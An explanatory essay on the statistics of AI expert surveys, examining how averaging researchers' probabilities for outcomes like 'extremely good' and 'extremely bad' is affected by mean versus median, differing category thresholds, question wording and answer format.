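# Averaging experts' probabilities for broad outcomes such as "extremely good" and "extremely bad"

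## The survey question and what its averages are taken to show

Expert surveys are a common way to estimate the probability of events that have no track record. In one format, each respondent divides 100% among a few broad outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the organisers publish the average share for each outcome. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have answered a question of this kind several times since 2012. Their average for "extremely bad", which includes human extinction, has been between 9% and 18%. Readers use such averages to summarise what the researchers think and to estimate the risk itself.

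Most of these surveys share a version of the question that begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." It then asks how good or bad the respondent thinks the overall effect on humanity will be "in the long run". Respondents assign probabilities, which must add up to 100%, to five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", for which the question gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. The three in between are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad". This wording comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the survey (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

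AI Impacts told its respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked them to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, as it does for a juror, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The question gives an example only for each of the two outer categories, and it sets no date for "the long run".

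A probability given in answer to this question is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts 5% on "extremely bad" believes that, if HLMI arrives, such a result is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty.

### Mean, median and linear pool

Suppose three researchers give "extremely bad" probabilities of 1%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 22%, and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. If the highest answer rose from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 32% and the median would stay at 5%.

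Statisticians speak of a linear pool when they use a weighted average of several people's probabilities as a probability in its own right. Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the probabilities that n people give to the same outcome, and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The pool is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The survey mean is a linear pool in which every weight equals 1/n. An analyst who trusted the first researcher twice as much as either of the others would use weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and would get 16.75% instead of 22%. People compute a mean to describe a set of answers, but they compute a pool to get one probability to work with.

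The average is conditional on HLMI existing, just as the individual answers are, and this is easy to forget. Suppose the same three researchers put 90%, 90% and 30% on HLMI ever existing. Multiplying each researcher's two probabilities gives unconditional probabilities of 0.9%, 4.5% and 18% for an extremely bad result from HLMI, with a mean of 7.8%. A reader who had only the two means, 22% for the conditional question and 70% for the arrival of HLMI, would multiply them and get 15.4%, about twice as much. That product is too high because the researcher who thinks an extremely bad result is most likely if HLMI exists also thinks HLMI is least likely to exist. So a published mean of 9% is an average of beliefs about a world with HLMI, and converting it to an unconditional average requires the individual answers.

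### The surveys and their results

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran the earliest of these surveys in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that is not confined to narrow tasks), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses.

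Their HLMI was a machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than the one AI Impacts set later. Their bottom category read "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents chose each share in steps of 1% and saw a running total, which was green at 100% and red otherwise. The mean for the bottom category was 18% over all 170 responses. By group, it was 24% among participants in the general-intelligence conferences, who gave 72 of the responses, 18% among those from the philosophy conference, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% in the Greek association.

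In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, charted 355 of their answers individually in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017). Each column shows how one person divided the 100% among the outcomes, and the columns run roughly in order of optimism. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* summarizes the same answers in one sentence, in which "the median researcher" sees a one in twenty chance that AI will be extremely bad on net.

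In late 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted authors from the same two conferences and recontacted the 2016 participants. In total, 373 people answered the five-category question. The survey defined HLMI for the new contacts as machines that together outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, but kept the 2016 definition for returning participants.

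ESPAI resumed in the summer of 2022, again with authors from NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 responses, some partial. For the October 2023 round, it widened the pool to six publication venues and offered each participant $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 participants, of whom 2,704 answered the five-category question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of both rounds, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. It reports 559 answers to the same question in 2022. Both rounds also asked participants directly, in separate questions, for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

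AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, the organisers e-mailed 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people responded, leaving 1,580 after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. Portfolio gives means and medians for the direct extinction questions but no figures for the five categories, so the table below ends with 2023.

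| Survey and year of answers | Answers | Figure | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Mean | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 355 | Median | 20% | | | | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 | Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 559 | Median | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
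| ESPAI 2022 | 559 | Mean | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,704 | Median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,704 | Mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

The two medians for 2016 are the ones that Grace and colleagues set beside their later results.

Each year's medians add up to less than 100%, with totals of 75% for 2019, 60% for 2022 and 75% for 2023. A median is the middle answer for one outcome, and a different person may have given each one. Zhang and colleagues write of "the median AI/ML researcher" who put 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2% on the five outcomes, but no one could have submitted those numbers as a division of 100%. The phrase is shorthand for five separate statistics, but it gives the impression of a typical person with a typical outlook.

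Means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because each respondent's percentages do. Adding the means of two categories also gives the mean for both together. Müller and Bostrom state in their abstract that experts see about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" development, which matches the sum of the means for those two categories, 13% and 18%. The means therefore form a complete set of probabilities that somebody could hold, even if no respondent does.

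In both ESPAI rounds with full figures, the mean is higher than the median in every category, and the gap is proportionally widest for the two extreme outcomes. The 2022 mean for "extremely bad" is nearly three times the median, and the mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median in both years. Comparisons over time therefore need to use either means or medians throughout. Much of the drop from a mean of 18% in 2012–13 to a median of 2% in 2019, for example, may come from the change of statistic rather than from researchers worrying less.

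Journalists sometimes confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience reported 5% as the "mean prediction" for human extinction or severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey, but 5% was the median. AI Impacts lists a mean of 16.2% for the same question.

A mean probability is also easy to confuse with a share of people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and that 9.7% of them expected an extremely negative long-run impact on humanity. That figure is close to ESPAI's 9% in 2023, but the two measure different things. The Cybernews figure is the share of respondents who chose that answer. Ten people did, and any of the other 93 may have thought the outcome possible. ESPAI's figure is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, and according to Grace and colleagues 58% of them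 put at least 5% on "extremely bad". A mean probability is guaranteed to equal the share of people who expect the outcome only when every respondent answers either 0% or 100%.

### Describing opinion and estimating the risk

The 9% average from 2023 describes the opinions of 2,704 people in one month of that year, and anyone with the individual answers can check it. Taken as an estimate of the risk, it means that if HLMI comes to exist, the chance of an extremely bad long-run result is around 9%, which checking the answers could not establish.

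The survey reports make claims both about what researchers believe and about what will happen. AI Impacts is describing opinion when it writes that the median respondent "believes" the probability to be 5%. Grace and colleagues fit a probability curve to each researcher's answers about the timing of HLMI, then average the curves with equal weights (a linear pool). They call the result a forecast, and in the 2023 round it gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

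Zhang and colleagues, working with the same kind of answers from 2019, replaced the mean with a method that uses medians, partly because earlier research had found that this method produces more accurate forecasts. The change hardly moved the year for a 50% chance. Forecast accuracy is a good reason to change the method if the aim is to estimate what will happen, but not if the aim is only to report what researchers said in 2019.

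In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Katja Grace distinguishes what the survey shows about researchers' opinions from whether those opinions are accurate. She writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The answers show that this is false, and would do so even if every worried researcher were mistaken about the risk. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, but not necessarily in forecasting or in the non-technical forces that shape how AI develops.

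A mean can describe opinion perfectly and still be useless as an estimate. Suppose the three researchers from the earlier example all put 5% on "extremely bad" because they took the number from the same badly flawed report. The mean of 5% matches what each of them believes, but as an estimate it is only as reliable as the report. Surveying three thousand people who had relied on the same report would not improve it.

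A mean can be a good guide to events without matching any expert's view. Suppose three researchers give an outcome probabilities of 1%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 22%, but two of them think the outcome unlikely and the third thinks it more likely than not. Suppose also that the same panel had judged a hundred unrelated events and split the same way each time, and that about 22 of the events had happened. The panel's mean would then be well calibrated, meaning that events it puts at 22% happen about 22% of the time, and it would be a better guide than any one member. Grace allows for this possibility. She argues that the researchers' predictions are so far apart that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that this leaves open whether their combined judgment is any good.

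Each claim also needs different evidence. To judge the mean as a description, readers need to see the individual answers and know whether they express what people believe. On one of the direct extinction questions of 2023, for instance, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk warns that the much closer agreement among AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

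The ideal test of the mean as an estimate would be to compare it with outcomes, but there are none yet. HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, can first arrive only once, if it arrives at all, and the long run comes after that. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, such as the record of averaged judgments on questions that have since been resolved.

A weaker defence of the estimate does not need a track record. Grace points out that AI policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone surveys researchers, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever happens to make the decision. That seems right, and it means the survey figure only has to be better than the decision-maker's own guess. But this argument supports consulting the answers without settling how to combine them. The 2023 answers for "extremely bad" give 9% by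 one rule and 5% by another, so a decision-maker who accepts everything Grace says still has to choose between the rules.

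## Whether experts mean the same thing by "extremely good" and "extremely bad"

Whatever the method, combining experts' answers makes sense only if they gave probabilities of the same outcome. If one researcher counts only human extinction as "extremely bad" and another also counts a lasting world dictatorship, they are estimating the probabilities of different events, and the average may not match anyone's probability of either event.

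### What respondents have to decide for themselves

ESPAI's question about the impact of HLMI doesn't specify what to compare a future with HLMI against. A respondent can compare it with the world today or with a future without HLMI. Suppose someone expects living standards to double over the next century without HLMI but rise by only 50% with it. They could count this as a gain because people would be better off than today, or as a loss because people would be worse off than they would have been without HLMI.

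"The long run" could mean fifty years or fifty thousand. Someone who expects thirty years of mass unemployment followed by centuries of prosperity would call the result bad if they were thinking of 2060 and good if they were thinking of 2500. One version of the direct extinction questions has a limit of 100 years and another has none, so comparing the answers gives some idea of how much a date matters. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that 41% of the people who saw the limit put the probability at 10% or more, against 47% of those who did not. The gap is modest, so most respondents who fear such a disaster probably expect it within a century. The comparison doesn't show how far ahead respondents look when they imagine good outcomes.

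Respondents also have to decide whose welfare counts. "Humanity" could mean the people alive now or everyone who might ever live. If AI made life so pleasant that people gradually stopped having children, and the last humans died content, a respondent who cares only about the people who exist at each point might not object to the extinction. Others would see it as the loss of everything that could have followed.

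People who agree on whose welfare counts may still weigh gains and losses differently. Someone who puts material comfort first might call a future of great wealth without political freedom "on balance good", while someone who thinks a permanent loss of freedom outweighs any amount of comfort might call it "extremely bad". Experts have to give an overall judgment without being told how to weigh comfort against freedom.

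An "extremely good" outcome is also "on balance good", because an outcome is good on balance if its gains exceed its losses by any amount. Respondents have to infer from the order of the list that "on balance good" means good but not extremely good, and then decide where one category ends and the other begins.

The two examples in the question give only limited help with that choice because they differ in kind. Rapid growth in human flourishing is a process that can be faster or slower, start from a low level, and stop after a few decades, whereas human extinction is final and has no degrees. A respondent could reasonably think the past century's large gains in health and income already qualify as rapid growth in flourishing, but nothing in that century came close to extinction. Someone who treats each example as the minimum for its category will therefore set a much lower bar for "extremely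 good" than for "extremely bad".

### A model of the category threshold

A simple model shows what these differences do to an average. Suppose that every possible outcome has a place on a single scale of how good it is, and call the outcome's position X. Respondent i has a belief distribution over X, which is a curve showing how likely they think each position is. They also have a category threshold, tᵢ, above which they call an outcome "extremely good". The percentage they report is

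rᵢ = Pᵢ(X > tᵢ)

where Pᵢ stands for that respondent's own probabilities. "Extremely bad" works the same way at the other end of the scale, with a lower threshold and the probability of falling below it.

Two experts who agree completely about the future can still report different probabilities if they define "extremely good" differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a standard normal belief, a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Ana calls anything above 0.5 extremely good, and Ben reserves the label for outcomes above 1.5. Ana therefore reports 31% and Ben reports 7%. Their mean is 19%, and a reader would conclude that they disagree sharply about AI.

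An expert whose threshold was midway between the two, at 1.0, would give a probability of 16%, which is lower than the mean of 19%. The mean is higher because the bell curve is tallest near the centre, so lowering a threshold adds more probability than raising it by the same amount removes. More generally, when experts' thresholds vary but all lie on the same side of the curve's centre, the experts with the loosest standards raise the mean by more than the strict ones lower it.

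In the model, experts who really disagree can also report the same probability. A third expert, Carla, is much more optimistic than Ben. Her belief has the same shape as his, but its centre is at 1. She also has a stricter standard, and calls an outcome extremely good only if it lies above 2.5. She reports 7%, as Ben does.

An analyst can't tell from the answers alone whether experts mean the same thing by "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Each expert who fully answers the five-category question gives only four independent numbers, because the five probabilities must total 100%. Even if the analyst assumes that each expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, the curve's centre, its spread and the four boundaries between categories make six unknowns per expert.

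The published 2023 means, 23% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad", could also reflect where experts set their thresholds rather than optimism. Someone whose belief follows a standard normal distribution centred on a neutral outcome would give the same two numbers if their thresholds were 0.74 standard deviations above neutral and 1.34 below it. That person thinks good and bad outcomes are equally likely but has a lower bar for "extremely good", which the choice of examples might encourage. The two good categories total 52% and the two bad ones 27%, which is better evidence of optimism because these totals don't depend on where "extremely" begins.

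Changes in the average over time may also reflect changes in how experts interpret the categories. The mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A respondent whose beliefs about outcomes followed the same standard normal distribution in both years would produce this drop by moving their threshold for "extremely bad" about a quarter of a standard deviation further out. That could happen if a year of public argument about extinction led people to read the category more narrowly. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the averages don't rule it out.

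### Evidence on how respondents read the labels

The survey's organisers accept that experts probably interpret the terms differently. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists among the survey's most serious limitations that it is "not entirely clear" what sort of extremely bad outcomes the experts imagine. Some respondents used the write-in boxes to mention risks other than extinction, including outcomes that would leave people alive but without power. In her experience, AI researchers also commonly express more concern about other problems than about extinction. She takes this as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability.

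Grace and colleagues draw a somewhat different conclusion, suggesting that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They base this on the similar medians, which were 5% or 10% for the direct extinction questions and 5% for "extremely bad". The two conclusions are compatible if respondents mostly had disempowerment in mind. However, similar medians are weak evidence that respondents were imagining the same outcomes, because people can give 5% to two quite different events.

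The means are further apart. In 2023, the direct question with no time limit had a mean of 16.2%, against 9% for "extremely bad". This order is surprising because the direct question, unlike the other question, does not ask respondents to assume that HLMI exists. Anyone who regards all such disempowerment as extremely bad, and who thinks AI is most dangerous once HLMI exists, should therefore give the direct question the lower number. The answer format may explain part of the reversal, since the direct question asks for a single probability and the other asks respondents to divide 100% among categories. The categories could also play a part, because some respondents may put a future in which humans have permanently lost control to AI but live comfortably under "more or less neutral" or even "on balance good".

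Some respondents may have counted outcomes other than extinction as "extremely bad." In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these participants, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did so for AI worsening economic inequality. A respondent who regards a lasting AI-supported dictatorship as extremely bad has a reason to give that category some probability without thinking of extinction. We can't tell from these answers how many did so. As the researchers note, people may call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous or because it is likely.

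Before using its survey questions, AI Impacts had trial respondents answer them while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were reaching their answers. This is a good way to find wording that people misunderstand, but it is less useful for a word like "extremely", which every trial respondent understands but each may apply at a different threshold. Grace says that the outcomes respondents imagined remain unclear, in the same document where she describes this testing.

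Experts may interpret even a carefully defined term differently. The survey asked some participants when machines could do every task, which it calls HLMI, and others when machines could do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues consider the two quite similar, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Yet in 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. They do not know why. The occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do. The five-category question assumes that HLMI exists, so people who picture HLMI differently are judging different worlds, even if they agree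 on what "extremely" means.

Grace replies that for many purposes there is no need to separate extinction from outcomes that are similarly disastrous for humanity. In the model, what a respondent imagines beyond the threshold makes no difference as long as everyone's threshold is in roughly the same place. That is a good answer if one researcher is thinking of extinction and another of permanent enslavement, and the reader only wants to know whether researchers take the possibility of disaster seriously. It does not help if a third researcher has put a long economic depression in the same category. Nor does it help a government choose between precautions, because measures against an engineered pandemic would do little to prevent a dictatorship. Grace also warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than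 "disempowerment" does.

If respondents' answers express what they believe, the 2023 mean of 9% is still an upper limit on their average probability of extinction given HLMI. Extinction is the question's example of an extremely bad outcome, so nearly every respondent must count it, whatever else they include. Each answer should then be at least as high as that person's probability of extinction.

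### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Readers of a survey report can also misunderstand what the respondents were estimating. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. An early question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match for what had happened.

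In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first presented the results as ordinary probabilities, writing that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of one closest to the slow scenario. But panelists had forecast a share of votes, which is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

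A worked case shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a panelist named David thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. He expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not, because some people will be impressed by anything. His average forecast for the share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

He thinks the most likely share is 15%. If he misreads the question and gives his own probability, he will write 20%. So he could answer 15%, 20% or 30% with the same beliefs, depending on what he thinks he should report. He can expect to score best with 30% if the scoring rule penalises the square of the error, and with 15% if it penalises the plain size of the error. A panelist in the middle of a long survey is unlikely to work out which answer the rule rewards.

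Readers raised the problem online soon after the report came out, and one participating forecaster said he had misread the question. The institute then corrected the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the correction cannot show how each panelist understood the question.

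The institute's unusual wording is sensible because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was slow or rapid. A vote gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can score the forecasts. People could also disagree about whether an outcome short of extinction was "extremely bad", and nobody has said who would decide.

The scenarios were also open to different readings, despite their detailed descriptions. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as a plateau close to current capability. The description that panelists read included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher, and AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic put the chance of reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand, while the researchers had also heard from people who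 thought the slow scenario had already come true. A two-word label with one example probably leaves more room for disagreement than these descriptions, which ran to several paragraphs.

A later LEAP question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer was 80%. This is a probability, but the event is still a vote by the panel. The institute's heading for the result, "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", again doesn't mention the vote.

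### Anchoring vignettes

Surveys can measure differences in how people use a label. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed one method, anchoring vignettes, in 2004. Respondents rate their own situation and then use the same scale to rate several short descriptions of imaginary people. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in those ratings show how each respondent uses the scale. An analyst can then record where each person's self-rating falls relative to their ratings of the vignettes.

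For the five-category question, the vignettes would describe futures instead of people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla read three descriptions. In future A, incomes everywhere reach the level of today's richest countries. Future B adds cures for most diseases, and future C adds a lasting end to war. Suppose also that the three futures lie at 1, 2 and 3 on the scale of how good an outcome is. Ana calls all three extremely good, Ben only B and C, and Carla only C. The survey team now knows that Ana's threshold is below 1, Ben's is between 1 and 2, and Carla's is between 2 and 3.

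These ratings are already a reason not to average the original answers. To get numbers it can average, the team could also ask the experts for the probability of a future at least as good as A, which gives everyone the same threshold.

| Expert | Centre of belief | Threshold for "extremely good" | Probability given to "extremely good" | Probability of a future at least as good as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
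| Ana | 0 | 0.5 | 31% | 16% |
| Ben | 0 | 1.5 | 7% | 16% |
| Carla | 1 | 2.5 | 7% | 50% |
| Mean | | | 15% | 27% |

Ana and Ben no longer appear to disagree, and Carla's optimism is now visible. The mean rises from 15% to 27%, and it now refers to an outcome that a reader can look up.

The method requires respondents to apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the main question, and to understand each vignette in the same way. The arguments over LEAP's slow scenario suggest that the second condition may not hold. Descriptions of whole societies also differ in many respects at once. If Ana prefers a rich dictatorship to a poor democracy and Ben prefers the reverse, they will rank the vignettes differently, and there is no common scale on which to place their thresholds. Vignettes also take time to read, and each one added to a survey will probably reduce the number of respondents.

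A vignette about extinction would be of little use, since almost everyone would give it the same rating. Vignettes about lesser disasters, such as a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, would be more informative because people might rate them differently.

### Numerical thresholds

A survey can also define its categories in numbers, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did for AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw the spread of the group's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could change their answers. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The format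 is close to ESPAI's, but each level came with a description.

"Catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If organisations and governments added no further precautions, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development.

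Numerical definitions show when two studies use one word for different things. Saeri and colleagues compare the results of their Delphi study with those of a forecasting tournament that set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. Estimates in the tournament ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, while those for all 24 risks in the Delphi study were above 5%. The two studies also had different participants, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. But without the definitions, a reader would see estimates of a "catastrophe" that differed by a factor of more than ten and couldn't tell that the two groups were estimating very different events.

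Two experts who read the same definition of a catastrophic risk could still be estimating very different events. An expert could count a risk as catastrophic because of deaths, financial loss or intangible harm, and the thresholds for these are not equivalent. One million deaths and $100 billion would be equally bad only if each death counted for $100,000, which is a very low value for a life. Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem and add that a permanent authoritarian regime, which their scale also treats as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They suspect that some experts focused on financial loss because it was easy to quantify.

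The scale has no numbers for intangible harms. Catastrophic harm to democracy, for example, is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and the expert has to judge what qualifies. The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion, the top of "severe", and $100 billion, the bottom of "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no category. The bar for "catastrophic" was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it after a pilot test in which six experts thought aloud as they used the scale, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the top of "severe" unchanged. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

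The study also raised the question of whose welfare counts. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, but all ten areas of harm on the scale concerned people and institutions. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which experts found difficult. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts.

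Even with a shared definition and three rounds of discussion, the experts gave sharply different probabilities to catastrophic outcomes. Some of this disagreement may come from the looser parts of the definition. But it also suggests that clearer wording would not remove most of the disagreement in a survey like ESPAI's, because experts differ in their beliefs as well as their thresholds.

Thresholds of this kind would be hard to apply to ESPAI's question, which has no time limit and asks about the overall result. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, yet few would say that the overall impact of motor vehicles has been extremely bad, because a count of deaths leaves out the benefits. "Extremely good" has no obvious unit either. LEAP has used well-known technologies as markers. For example, it asked experts for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 will match that of electricity,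 and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave 35% on average in 2026. But the scale measures only the size of the impact, so a technology could reach the top of it by doing great good or great harm.

Extinction alone is the clearest threshold available, since hardly anyone would dispute whether it had happened. But even AI Impacts' direct extinction questions also include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace explains that she wanted to cover every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, not only those in which everyone dies. With this wording, respondents again have to decide for themselves what is similar enough.

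## How the answer format changes the numbers people give

In ESPAI's 2023 results, the mean probability was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. This gap is hard to explain, because the broader category has the lower mean. The gap doesn't appear in the medians, which were both 5%. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the figures a direct contradiction.

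The assumption about HLMI explains little of the gap. The direct question covers AI of any kind, including systems that fall short of HLMI. If a respondent puts 90% on HLMI ever existing and 9% on an extremely bad result if it does, HLMI contributes 8.1 percentage points to their overall probability of disaster. To reach 16.2%, they would need another 8.1 points from weaker AI, making it as dangerous in total as HLMI. Some people may believe this, perhaps because they expect AI-designed viruses long before machines can do every task, but it would be a strange view for the average researcher.

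Differences between the samples explain even less. AI Impacts asked everyone the five-category question, then randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the direct question. The version with a mean of 16.2% had 1,321 answers, so its sampling error was about 0.6 percentage points. The three versions together had 2,637 answers, 67 fewer than the 2,704 for the five-category question. If those 67 people had all answered 0%, the 16.2% would have fallen only to about 15.8%.

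Differences in how people interpret "extremely bad" may matter more, and so may the order of the questions. According to AI Impacts, respondents saw the five-category question early in the survey and the direct one at the end, so the questions in between could have changed their answers. But the most obvious remaining difference is the format. People divide 100% among five categories for one question and give a single number for the other.

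### Partition dependence

People who are unsure of a probability often start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust, usually by too little. That starting point is 20% with five categories and 50% with a yes-or-no question. Psychologists call the result partition dependence, because the probabilities people state depend on how the question divides the possibilities.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) that rewording a question can be enough to change the probabilities people give. They asked some participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first brings two possibilities to mind (Sunday will be hottest or it won't) and the second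 brings seven, one for each day. Dividing the probability equally among the possibilities gives Sunday 50% in the first case and about 14% in the second. In four studies with questions of this kind, people's answers leaned towards the equal share suggested by the wording.

Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a format closer to ESPAI's, in which people divide probability among a list of events that covers every possibility. Across five studies, participants leaned towards giving each event the same probability, whichever list they saw. People who knew more about the subject leaned less, but leading experts in decision analysis, a field that relies on eliciting probabilities from others, still did so.

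Fox and Clemen linked their results to an older experiment. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full list put about 8% on this last category. Another group saw the list with three of the named causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its probability should have risen to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%.

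AI researchers' knowledge of AI should reduce the effect, but none of them has seen the long-run results of HLMI. Format affected their answers elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability. In 2023, the group given fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the group given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

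Some respondents also seem to have divided 100% among probabilities that didn't have to add up to 100%. Questions about timing asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. These probabilities can't fall as the period gets longer, yet 206 of the 2,752 people who answered such questions gave at least one set of probabilities that fell. Some of them also gave sets that added up to 100%, as if the three periods were separate categories. The researchers removed these answers before calculating the forecasts.

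### An illustration with equal shares

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as an explanation of ESPAI. Suppose a respondent believes the probability of an outcome is p, and the question has n categories. The respondent gives some weight, w, to equal shares and the rest to their own belief, so the reported number is

r = (1 − w)p + w/n

Let the belief be 5% and the weight on equal shares 20%. With five categories, the respondent reports

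0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

With a yes-or-no question, the respondent reports

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

If the average belief across a whole sample is 5%, the means are also 8% and 14%. The difference in format alone nearly doubles the mean, and both means are well above the average belief.

These numbers are not far from ESPAI's 9% and 16.2%, and a belief of about 5.5% with a weight of 24% would match those two figures exactly. But the model has two adjustable values and only two figures to match, so the good fit is not evidence that the model is right.

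The simplest version is clearly wrong in one respect. If everyone gave 20% of the weight to equal shares, nobody could answer below 10% on a yes-or-no question, even if they thought the risk was zero, but 53% of respondents answered below 10%. A version that fits better has 80% of people reporting their belief of 5% and the other 20% reporting equal shares outright. The means are still 8% and 14%, but both medians are now 5%, as in ESPAI.

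The 2022 results are harder to explain. The mean for "extremely bad" was 14% and the mean for the same direct question was 15.7%, a gap of less than two points, compared with more than seven the following year. AI Impacts used the same formats in both years, so a constant pull towards equal shares should have produced similar gaps. Only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, which leaves a sampling error of nearly two points, and the true gap may have been larger. Even so, something other than format probably contributed to the change, such as a shift in how people interpreted "extremely bad".

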